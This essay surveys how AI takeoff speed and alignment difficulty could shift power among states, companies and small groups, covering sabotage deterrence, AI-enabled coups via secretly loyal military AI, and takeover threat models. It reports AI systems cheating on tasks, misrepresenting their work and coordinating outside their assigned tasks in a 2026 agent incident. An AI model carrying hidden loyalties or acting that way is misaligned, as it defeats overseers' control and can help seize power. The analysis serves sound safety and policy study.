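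Progress in robotics is more directly relevant to Fukuyama's argument. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. General-purpose language models are less reliable. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in a simulation (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). These results show that AI can do some physical work, but not how fast robots could build mines, power stations and more robots, or whether local residents would allow it.

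If Fukuyama is right, delays in building things would help followers. Suppose a leader's AI designs a new kind of factory that takes two years to build. A rival four months behind in AI could start building its own when the leader's was a sixth finished. The same delays would do little to protect the rival from a cyberattack, which requires no construction.

### Would nuclear weapons protect a weaker state?

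The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The historian David Alan Rosenberg puts the American stockpile at nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. American leaders also didn't know how soon their monopoly would end. In 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

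The leader in AI might be similarly unsure how long its lead would last, and its government might be just as unwilling to start a war. But as soon as the leader had trained a superintelligent system, it could run as many copies as its chips allowed, instead of having to build up a stockpile one weapon at a time.

A weaker state that has nuclear weapons is much harder to dominate, because an attacker has to stop almost all of them. Suppose the state has 200 warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is only about 13%. To raise it to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.97% chance of stopping each warhead. It would also have to trust a plan it could never fully test.

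Advanced AI might make such an attack more feasible by finding submarines and mobile launchers, guiding interceptors, or breaking into the systems that transmit launch orders. A single successful intrusion into those systems could disable many weapons at once. But finding and intercepting weapons requires sensors and interceptors, which take time to build. A state that saw them being built could add decoys and launchers, or keep its command systems off computer networks. Even an attacker that expected to succeed might decide that the risk of losing several cities was too great.

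Nuclear deterrence also has a limited scope. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation if an enemy is about to destroy it, but the threat is hardly credible if its country's companies are losing customers or a rival's economy is growing faster. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The rest would have to rely on allies or inflict more losses than an invader would accept, as Vietnam and Afghanistan did against an American army with far better technology. In both wars the weaker side was willing to bear more losses for longer. Robot soldiers could weaken that advantage, because the stronger country would no longer have to risk its citizens' lives.

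### Attack and defence with advanced AI

In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence. Chan and colleagues think the two might keep pace, since both consist mostly of digital work. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubted this, arguing that attackers and defenders tend to find different flaws. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is one way around this problem. If the proof rules out a certain kind of flaw, even a far more capable attacker can't find one in that program. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people already use this method on code written by AI. Formal verification doesn't protect against mistakes in the specification, faulty hardware or employees who take bribes.

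Biology favours attack more clearly. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. A contagious disease would be a poor weapon of conquest for a state unless it could protect its own population first. A misaligned AI, or a group indifferent to its own survival, would not face that restraint.

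Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks defenders could do much better than this suggests. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If AI can transform industry within a few years, he argues, other people should also have much better tools by then.

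Buterin suggests defending against airborne diseases with cleaner indoor air, tests that detect infections immediately, and treatments that strengthen the immune system in the nose and lungs. He guesses that together these could cut the spread of such diseases 10- to 20-fold. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so a reduction near the top of that range would stop even measles from spreading. He expects computer security to favour defence eventually, as developers remove flaws faster than they add them. People could also use their own AI systems to warn them of manipulation.

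Buterin's argument shows that a large lead in AI would not automatically leave everyone else helpless, but it is less persuasive if the takeoff is very fast. Installing air filters in millions of buildings takes time, and the political and material obstacles that Fukuyama describes would slow it further. Defenders also have to prepare for many kinds of attack, while an attacker can wait for a gap. And they need tools that the leader can't switch off, because a country that rents all its security software from the leading AI company might lose its defences when it most needs them.

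### Deterrence by sabotage

A weaker state might instead try to stop the leader before it builds superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

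Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A controlled superintelligence may give the rival overwhelming military power, and an uncontrolled one may endanger everyone. The threatened state could start with spying and then covertly sabotage training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack power supplies or bomb data centres. A government that expected such a response would have less reason to try for superintelligence on its own. They think the major powers already deter each other in roughly this way. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

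In RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr dispute the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is easy to recognise, whereas MAIM would require a state to attack first because of what a research project might later achieve. The state could misjudge the project and start a war over a harmless one, or wait for certainty and act too late.

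A software intelligence explosion would be especially hard to detect, since it could take place in existing data centres. METR found AI's contribution to progress hard to judge even with Anthropic's cooperation, which foreign spies would not have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence would need an earlier and clearer trigger than a bid for superintelligence. Governments could choose an observable trigger, such as a limit on the size of training runs, but a developer might make dangerous progress without exceeding it.

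Under this proposal, a slow takeoff gives governments more time to detect a project, issue warnings and negotiate. But if capabilities rise gradually, no single step may seem worth a war, and the leader could pass each one without provoking an attack. A fast takeoff makes the danger more obvious, if rivals notice it, but may leave them only weeks to respond.

Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because a developer can keep copies of its model weights in several places and resume work after an attack. A four-month delay would still let a rival catch up with a developer that was four months ahead, if the rival kept working. But to prevent superintelligence altogether, states would have to monitor one another indefinitely, which would get harder as training software improved. At the recent rate of improvement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at about threefold a year, a training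 run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years.

Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could give rivals a reason to strike first. The leader could also use sabotage, and better AI would probably improve its cyberattacks. It might damage its rivals' projects while protecting its own, as Davidson feared. Missiles depend less on having the best AI, so a weaker nuclear power could still threaten the leader's data centres, but carrying out that threat would risk nuclear war.

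## Could a few people take control inside a country?

A balance of power between states would not stop a handful of people from taking control inside each one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them. AI that did the supporters' work and always obeyed would remove this check.

### Why coups need other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson explains their reasoning in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Military coups, in which officers seize power abruptly, are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson thinks a more realistic danger there is an executive coup, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts and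 the legislature with loyalists. He gives Venezuela as a complete example and Hungary as a recent case of a country moving in that direction.

Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince them that everyone else has already accepted the coup. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. Or they might gather the senior officers, declare that all of them have agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because the others don't know what their colleagues think and it is dangerous to ask.

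Whether a soldier joins a coup can depend heavily on how likely they think it is to succeed. Suppose being on the losing side carries a penalty of 100, and supporting the coup carries a further penalty of 20, whether or not it succeeds, because the soldier dislikes it. If they think the coup's chance of success is q, their expected penalty is 100(1 − q) + 20 for joining and 100q for resisting, so joining is better for them once q is above 60%. But if breaking their oath made the penalty for supporting the coup 100 instead of 20, they would have nothing to gain by joining even if the coup were certain to succeed.

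Davidson thinks a president attempting an executive coup would get little help from American soldiers, because they strongly oppose breaking the law, are loyal to the Constitution, and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too. Whoever wrote the instructions for robot soldiers would decide how much weight the robots gave the law. Davidson warns that current American law might make it completely legal to program military robots simply to obey the president.

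Civilians can also make a coup fail by refusing to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. The country could not function well without the people who opposed the regime. A government that could replace them with AI would have less reason to give up power.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

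Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. In the most straightforward, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Leaders who want more power now have to justify each step to their supporters, some of whom will object to mass surveillance or violence against protesters. AI officials might not object.

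A few people could take control of a country even in a slow takeoff. A government could automate its tax office, then its police and then its army over twenty years, and each step might save money and win public support. Replacing soldiers would take time even in a fast takeoff, because factories would have to build the robots. A slow takeoff would give legislatures more time to regulate these systems, but legislatures would have to act before the government stopped depending on people who could refuse orders.

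An AI system could also have a **hidden loyalty**, appearing to serve its official users while secretly serving someone else. The head of an AI company, for example, might train a model to help them take power and then sell it to the army. Davidson argued to Filan that a coup could succeed even if only 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters, as long as the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

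Buying from several companies therefore gives less protection than it seems to. If five companies each supplied a fifth of an army's robots, the plotters might need to corrupt only one company's model. The other robots would help stop the plot only if they were prepared to intervene.

Hidden loyalties could work in a slow takeoff too, as corrupted models gradually spread through the government. But they would be easier to create once AI did most AI research, because fewer people would be able to notice them. Suppose each person working on a model had a 2% chance of discovering and reporting the plot, independently of the others. The plot would stay secret about 13% of the time with 100 people and about 90% of the time with five. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less AI research could also lose the expertise they need to find problems. They fear that a misaligned AI could corrupt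 the development of its successors, and a person could use the same method to pass a hidden loyalty from one model to the next. A fast takeoff would also leave less time to test each model.

Finally, a small group could have **exclusive access** to AI much better than anyone else's. An executive coup usually involves a long struggle between the leader and the institutions that resist. Davidson thinks that a group with far better AI than its opponents could gain a large advantage in this struggle. Chan and colleagues suggest that such a group might use AI to persuade a few key decision-makers.

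Exclusive access depends most on a fast takeoff because it requires a large capability gap, and a lead of a few months creates one only when progress is fast. In a slow takeoff, a government could still create a large gap by reserving the best models for a few officials and forbidding developers to sell them to anyone else. People inside an AI company already have an advantage because they can use its models before the public can.

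### Using temporary power to change the rules

A small group might need only a brief advantage to take control. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change could temporarily increase political elites' actual power, which they could use to capture institutions. Cunningham and colleagues do not model this, but an older economic theory underlies the idea.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, distinguish between de jure power, which comes from political institutions such as a constitution, and de facto power, which comes from wealth, force and the ability to organise. Groups with de facto power try to change institutions to gain more de jure power in the future. Institutions usually change slowly, but a new technology can suddenly give one group much more de facto power.

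Suppose a governing party is the only one with access to far better AI for eight months. It uses this advantage to redraw electoral districts, appoint judges for life and replace the leaders of the army. The opposition then gets equally good AI, but it still has to compete under the new rules. A ceiling on AI's capabilities would not help much either, because these changes would stay in place after the opposition caught up.

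A shift in de facto power can also have the opposite effect. In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England, the growth of Atlantic trade and changes in the land market enriched merchants and landowners, which Acemoglu and colleagues argue helped them limit the king's power. The result depends on who gains from a new technology and how long before everyone else. Fast progress would not give elites a temporary advantage if the opposition, the courts and the public could use the new AI as soon as the government could.

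Acemoglu and colleagues also explain that a bargain between rulers and citizens might fail because powerful people cannot bind themselves not to use their power later. A government might promise everyone a generous income from AI in return for accepting automation, but it would have little reason to keep the promise once people could no longer threaten to strike or rebel. Citizens would be safer if they kept a way to enforce the bargain, such as a vote that could remove the government or a share in the AI companies.

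### The intelligence curse

People could also lose power without a coup if governments and companies no longer had much reason to invest in them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on income tax gains from good schools, reliable courts and new businesses, which also make its citizens better able to demand things from it.

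Some governments get much of their income from oil or minerals. Countries rich in these resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine think this happens partly because a government that can sell oil has less reason to educate people and then tax what they earn. They expect AI to have a similar effect. If AI did most of the work, governments would tax AI companies and the businesses that used AI, and spending on education or welfare would bring in little revenue.

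They think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them because its oil will eventually run out, whereas AI would not. An oil-rich government also needs people to run its ministries and its army, but AI might do that work too.

One objection is that companies need customers, so they would suffer if ordinary people had no income. Drago and Laine reply that an economy can run without most people as consumers. A mining company could sell metal to a robot manufacturer, which could sell robots to a data centre, which could sell AI services to the mining company and the government. This economy would produce whatever its owners wanted, which might be space travel, military power or luxury.

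This argument holds even in a slow takeoff, as long as AI replaces most human work and the income goes to relatively few owners. That could happen over thirty years, even if many companies had equally good AI. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this share to rise towards the share that oil-rich states get from oil.

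### Testing the comparison with oil

Resource wealth doesn't always lead governments to neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, each then spent decades under a single ruler, and each earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

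Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share resource wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work with advanced AI, because surveillance could reveal a rebellion early and autonomous drones could defeat it.

Norway is a more encouraging example. It gets about 30% of government revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while countries that were already fairly democratic avoided this. This suggests that AI revenue would do less harm in an established democracy than in an autocracy.

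Botswana and Venezuela show that a long democratic history is not always necessary or sufficient for democracy to survive resource wealth. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 voters removed a party that had governed for 58 years. Venezuela had elected governments for four decades while it exported oil, and then went through the executive coup that Davidson describes.

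Voters can also keep their influence when they do little paid work. Pensioners, for example, receive a large share of public spending in most rich democracies, partly because so many of them vote. This suggests that Drago and Laine's economic argument is incomplete for countries with working elections. Politicians there would still have to please voters who paid no tax, unless the owners of AI could first weaken elections or dominate them through lobbying and persuasion.

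However, pensioners and the citizens of every oil-rich democracy live alongside people whose work the government needs. About 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army. Even in Venezuela, a strike at the state oil company in December 2002 cut production drastically, and the government dismissed around 18,000 workers to regain control. No country has yet had a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour, so evidence from oil-rich countries can only show the effects of needing less tax.

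AI companies may also be harder to tax than oil fields. Norway could tax oil heavily because the oil could not be moved, but an AI developer might threaten to build its next data centre abroad. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI to support its citizens would fall behind its competitors. Existing data centres are hard to move, and a group of countries could agree on a common tax. Still, the competition between states that preserves a multipolar world could make it harder for each state to share the gains from AI among its citizens.

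### Domestic checks in late 2026

**Competition between AI companies** is the main protection against exclusive access. The leading closed models are close in ability and open models are only months behind, so a group inside one company would find it hard to have much better AI than everyone else for long, unless it kept a large advance secret. Competition does less to prevent open loyalty, because a president who wanted obedient robots could buy them from any company willing to supply them.

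**Courts** depend on other people to carry out their orders. Today, an official who ignores a judge risks arrest by police who accept the judge's authority. If the police were AI systems that obeyed only the president, the judge's order might have no effect. Courts are also slow, and the faster AI improved, the more would change before a case ended. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between their branches, which could help courts and legislatures keep up with the executive.

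Developers could also make **AI systems that obey the law**, even when their owners order them to break it. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars proposed this in 2025, and Chan and colleagues list it among the safeguards policymakers should consider for government AI. Such a system would refuse to arrest judges or shoot peaceful protesters. It would help less against an executive coup carried out through new laws and appointments, because the leader would be changing the rules the AI followed.

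In a constitutional crisis where two people claimed to be president, an AI soldier might not know whose orders were legal. Doing nothing may not be safe, because Davidson's example shows that a small disloyal minority can win when everyone else does nothing. An AI that intervened on its own judgement could stop a coup, but it could also join the wrong side by mistake, and a misaligned AI could use the crisis to take power for itself. Someone would also have to check that each system followed the law and had no hidden loyalty.

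By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published documents describing how their models should behave. Chan and colleagues propose that governments publish similar information about the AI they use. This would let outsiders see whose orders a system was supposed to follow, but it wouldn't prove that the system behaved as described.

**Wide access to capable models** would help people notice and resist abuses. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. A newspaper, for example, could use it to search thousands of government contracts. Open models already offer some protection, because companies and governments cannot easily withdraw downloaded copies. But the same models could help criminals and terrorists, and access to a good model would not by itself let citizens stop an automated army.

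**Outside evaluators** could look for dangers that the public can't see. A company could have a model with a hidden loyalty, or one that is a large secret advance, for months before releasing it. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. They compare this with American regulation of banks and of nuclear power stations, which have on-site inspectors.

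Progress on this has been uneven. California and New York adopted laws on advanced AI in 2025, and the European Commission published a code of practice. But Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. Some companies report measurements voluntarily. METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that outsiders can get substantial access when a company agrees, although Anthropic's redactions limited what the public could learn.

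Stronger oversight of companies could also give a government more power to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow every AI developer except one it favoured. A president could then gain exclusive access to the best AI through the system meant to prevent it. Evaluators would protect better against this if they also reported to the legislature, the courts or the public, and if the president could not dismiss them.

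## Does the difficulty of alignment decide who ends up with power?

A small group that wants to seize power with AI needs AI that obeys it. The difficulty of alignment therefore affects which people hold power, as well as whether people hold power at all. Alignment is easy if the training companies would do anyway produces systems that follow instructions even after they become far more capable than people. It is hard if that training produces systems that pursue other goals and if preventing this takes years of extra research.

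### Four combinations

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment** | The few people who command the leading system | Many states and companies, each with AI that obeys it |
| **Hard alignment** | The leading AI system, or several systems | People at first, then AI systems if research has not caught up |

If alignment is easy and takeoff is fast, a lead of a few months becomes a wide capability gap, and the leading system uses its advantage for the people in charge of it, who could be a company's executives or a government that has taken over the project. According to *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, an article in the Hungarian online magazine Qubit, Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, warns that a handful of people, or even one, would then control the world's only army of superintelligent AI.

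If alignment is hard and takeoff is fast, developers might have only weeks to notice that something is wrong. An AI with a large enough advantage could take over in many ways with little risk of failure, so even a weak reason to do it might be enough. The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which misaligned AI is in control and another in which a few executives and politicians are.

If alignment is easy and takeoff is slow, the outcome would be closest to the present world. Rival companies and states would have AI of similar ability, and each system would serve its owners. But this would protect the division of power among states and companies better than the division between rulers and citizens, because a government could still spend twenty years using AI to replace the people who can refuse its orders.

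The outcome is hardest to predict when alignment is hard and takeoff is slow. Misaligned systems would misbehave while people could still correct them, and developers could learn from the failures. A system that wanted more power would also face rivals almost as capable as itself, so it might wait or bargain instead of attacking. But businesses and armies would have years to come to depend on systems nobody fully understood. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes people can use AI to monitor AI, and can keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. Zvi points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

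Speed and difficulty also affect each other. Suppose that making superintelligent AI safe requires three years of research at today's pace. A five-year takeoff would leave enough time, but an eight-month takeoff would not unless AI sped up safety research too. If AI made that research ten times as fast, three years of work would take under four months. Chan and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can help, a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. But people would have to judge research done by systems that might not be aligned, and Chan and colleagues consider using AI reliably to oversee AI an unsolved problem.

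### Obedient AI and human power

The better alignment works, the more a ruler can rely on AI soldiers and officials. A president planning a coup with robots that might ignore orders would have the same worry as a general whose troops might refuse to fire. If alignment is hard, it could therefore deter a coup, but only if the plotters knew their AI might disobey. Overconfident plotters might use AI to defeat their human opponents and then lose control of it themselves.

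For this reason, progress in alignment could make people much safer from AI without making power much more likely to stay divided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over, and that if it doesn't, a small group has a 20% chance of seizing power with AI. The chance that power stays divided is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If better alignment cuts the first risk to 10% but raises the second to 50%, that chance is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If it raised the second risk above about 56%, power would be less likely to stay divided than before.

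Most people would still prefer the better-aligned AI, because an AI takeover could kill everyone. But the example shows that it matters whom a system obeys and when it refuses. AI that obeys the law could reduce both the risk of an AI takeover and the risk that someone uses AI to seize power, whereas a system that obeys one person perfectly reduces only the first.

### Would many AI systems be safer than one?

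In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence, takeoff speed doesn't affect the number of winners. They also argue that people would probably be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of being safe. If many systems survive, the law of large numbers implies that about 10% of them will be aligned, and those systems can advocate for humanity.

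Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might have influence even if most systems were misaligned, just as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. Their conclusion is tentative. Many systems could fight a long war that none could win, with people as the civilian casualties, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that one system would be safer if this were likely enough.

The argument works best if each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, we would expect two aligned ones, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the 20 systems instead belong to five families, and all the members of a family turn out the same way, the chance of at least one aligned system falls to 41%. With two families it is 19%, and with one it is 10%. The number of separate attempts at alignment therefore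 matters more than the number of systems.

The 10% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that today's training methods work on one system in ten, in which case building more systems would produce more aligned ones. Or it could mean that we are 90% sure the methods don't work on superintelligent systems at all, in which case a thousand systems built with them would probably all be misaligned.

The second meaning seems closer to the present situation, because the leading developers use similar training methods. They train a model on vast amounts of text, then reward it for answers that people like or that a computer can check. If such training tends to produce systems that prioritize a high score over what people intended, it will probably do so at several companies.

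A model can also inherit faults from another model whose output it trains on. Owain Evans's research group has studied subliminal learning, in which a student model trains on data written by a teacher model, such as lists of numbers, and can pick up the teacher's preferences even though the data never mention them. The effect appears mainly when both models started from the same base model, which suggests that it is a greater danger within one company's line of models than between companies. But trailing companies also train their models on leading models' answers, which can pass on more obvious faults.

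Even if failures were independent, **cooperation among misaligned systems** could defeat the aligned minority. If the other 90% have different goals and distrust one another, an aligned 10% might hold the balance of power. But if the misaligned systems can agree on how to divide the world, the aligned ones face an alliance nine times as numerous. Chan and colleagues discuss a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents with separate tasks coordinated and acted well outside those tasks. All of them came from one developer, so the incident is better evidence of cooperation between closely related systems than of cooperation between rivals' systems. The comparison with small states is also weak, because small states can offer their partners markets, votes or military bases, whereas people might have little to offer AI that could do all their work.

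Aligned systems could also be weaker. The AI researcher Michael Cohen argues that training an AI to maximise its long-term reward gives it a reason to stop people from interfering with that reward. In *The loss of control of AI* (2026), he lists ways to remove this incentive, such as training the AI to imitate people or to care only about the near future, but finds that these methods seem to make it less capable. If so, aligned systems could make up 10% of all AI systems but have much less than 10% of the power.

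Finally, the argument assumes that a few aligned systems are enough to protect people. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, for example with an engineered disease, having many systems would be more dangerous. If each system independently has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that 20 systems are all aligned is only 12%. Having many systems can therefore do harm when alignment usually works but attack is easy. It helps most when alignment usually fails and defence is easy.

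### Spending a lead on safety

A developer three months ahead of its rivals can spend up to three months on extra safety work and still be the first to build a more capable system, while one that is two weeks ahead has only two weeks. If it takes longer, a rival gets there first, and the outcome depends on how careful that rival is. Close competition makes AI-enabled coups harder, but it also leaves each developer less time to make its AI safe.

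Developers might not even use all the time they have. According to Qubit, Kokotajlo recently asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which leaves one month for safety. This was an informal show of hands, and it measured what people expected a company to do, but many of them were in a good position to judge.

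In July 2026, 1,224 people at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom.

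In a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, whether two rivals choose to race depends on the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible outcomes. Both rivals may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will not. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the follower hurries to overtake it. In the model, this fourth outcome ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its supply of chips does not end it. A larger advantage for the winner makes agreement harder. A fast takeoff would probably increase that advantage, so rivals might find it hardest to agree when they had the least time for safety work.

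In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision. He called six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

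Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, more than Kokotajlo's audience expected a company to sacrifice. But the audience was thinking of a later time, when research is fully automated and a week's delay could matter much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's model's median estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic put off one large training run but continued its other research.

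Other measures would slow progress more. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute it can spend on making AI more capable. The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates, which assume the waiting periods apply throughout takeoff.

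| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
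| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that 14-day waiting periods would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day periods by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All these estimates rely on related models of takeoff, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. They also measure only lost time, and six weeks of better security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as before.

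Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original and the new date. It accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. The post also cites a larger sacrifice, which Amodei described in October when he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

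Rivalry might also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that other companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks this works better for a leading company but admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The method suits practices that help with recruitment better than a long delay that would let a competitor overtake.

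### How hard does alignment look now?

Paul Christiano gave the most detailed recent case for expecting alignment to be hard in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. He proposed an economic test for a slow takeoff that is still in use, helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions on Earth and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

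Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes they will be more careful but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He has no quantitative model behind these judgements and knows of no set of similar past events from which to estimate the probability.

Christiano's coin-flip estimate of AI takeover depends on both the speed of AI development and the difficulty of alignment. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also thinks that, if nothing slows development, there is a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Somebody who agreed with him about alignment but expected AI to take twenty more years to become that capable could reasonably give a much lower estimate of takeover. According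 to Qubit, the AI Futures Project's members put the chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction at between 10% and 30%. Their estimate isn't directly comparable with Christiano's, since people might survive a takeover.

Christiano's main evidence comes from how developers train AI. Training rewards a model for scoring well, and cheating sometimes earns a higher score than doing the task properly. Developers can penalise the cheating they notice, but models sometimes respond by cheating in less noticeable ways. Christiano regards the available fixes as promising but partial. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that the training method he helped invent will probably break down at some point. His organisation is working on an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

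Chan and colleagues also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Christiano argues that the OpenAI incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents neither treated people as obstacles to overcome nor tried to take control permanently. Those are large exceptions, but the incident does show that agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes just because it helps with a task, even if they have no general hostility to people.

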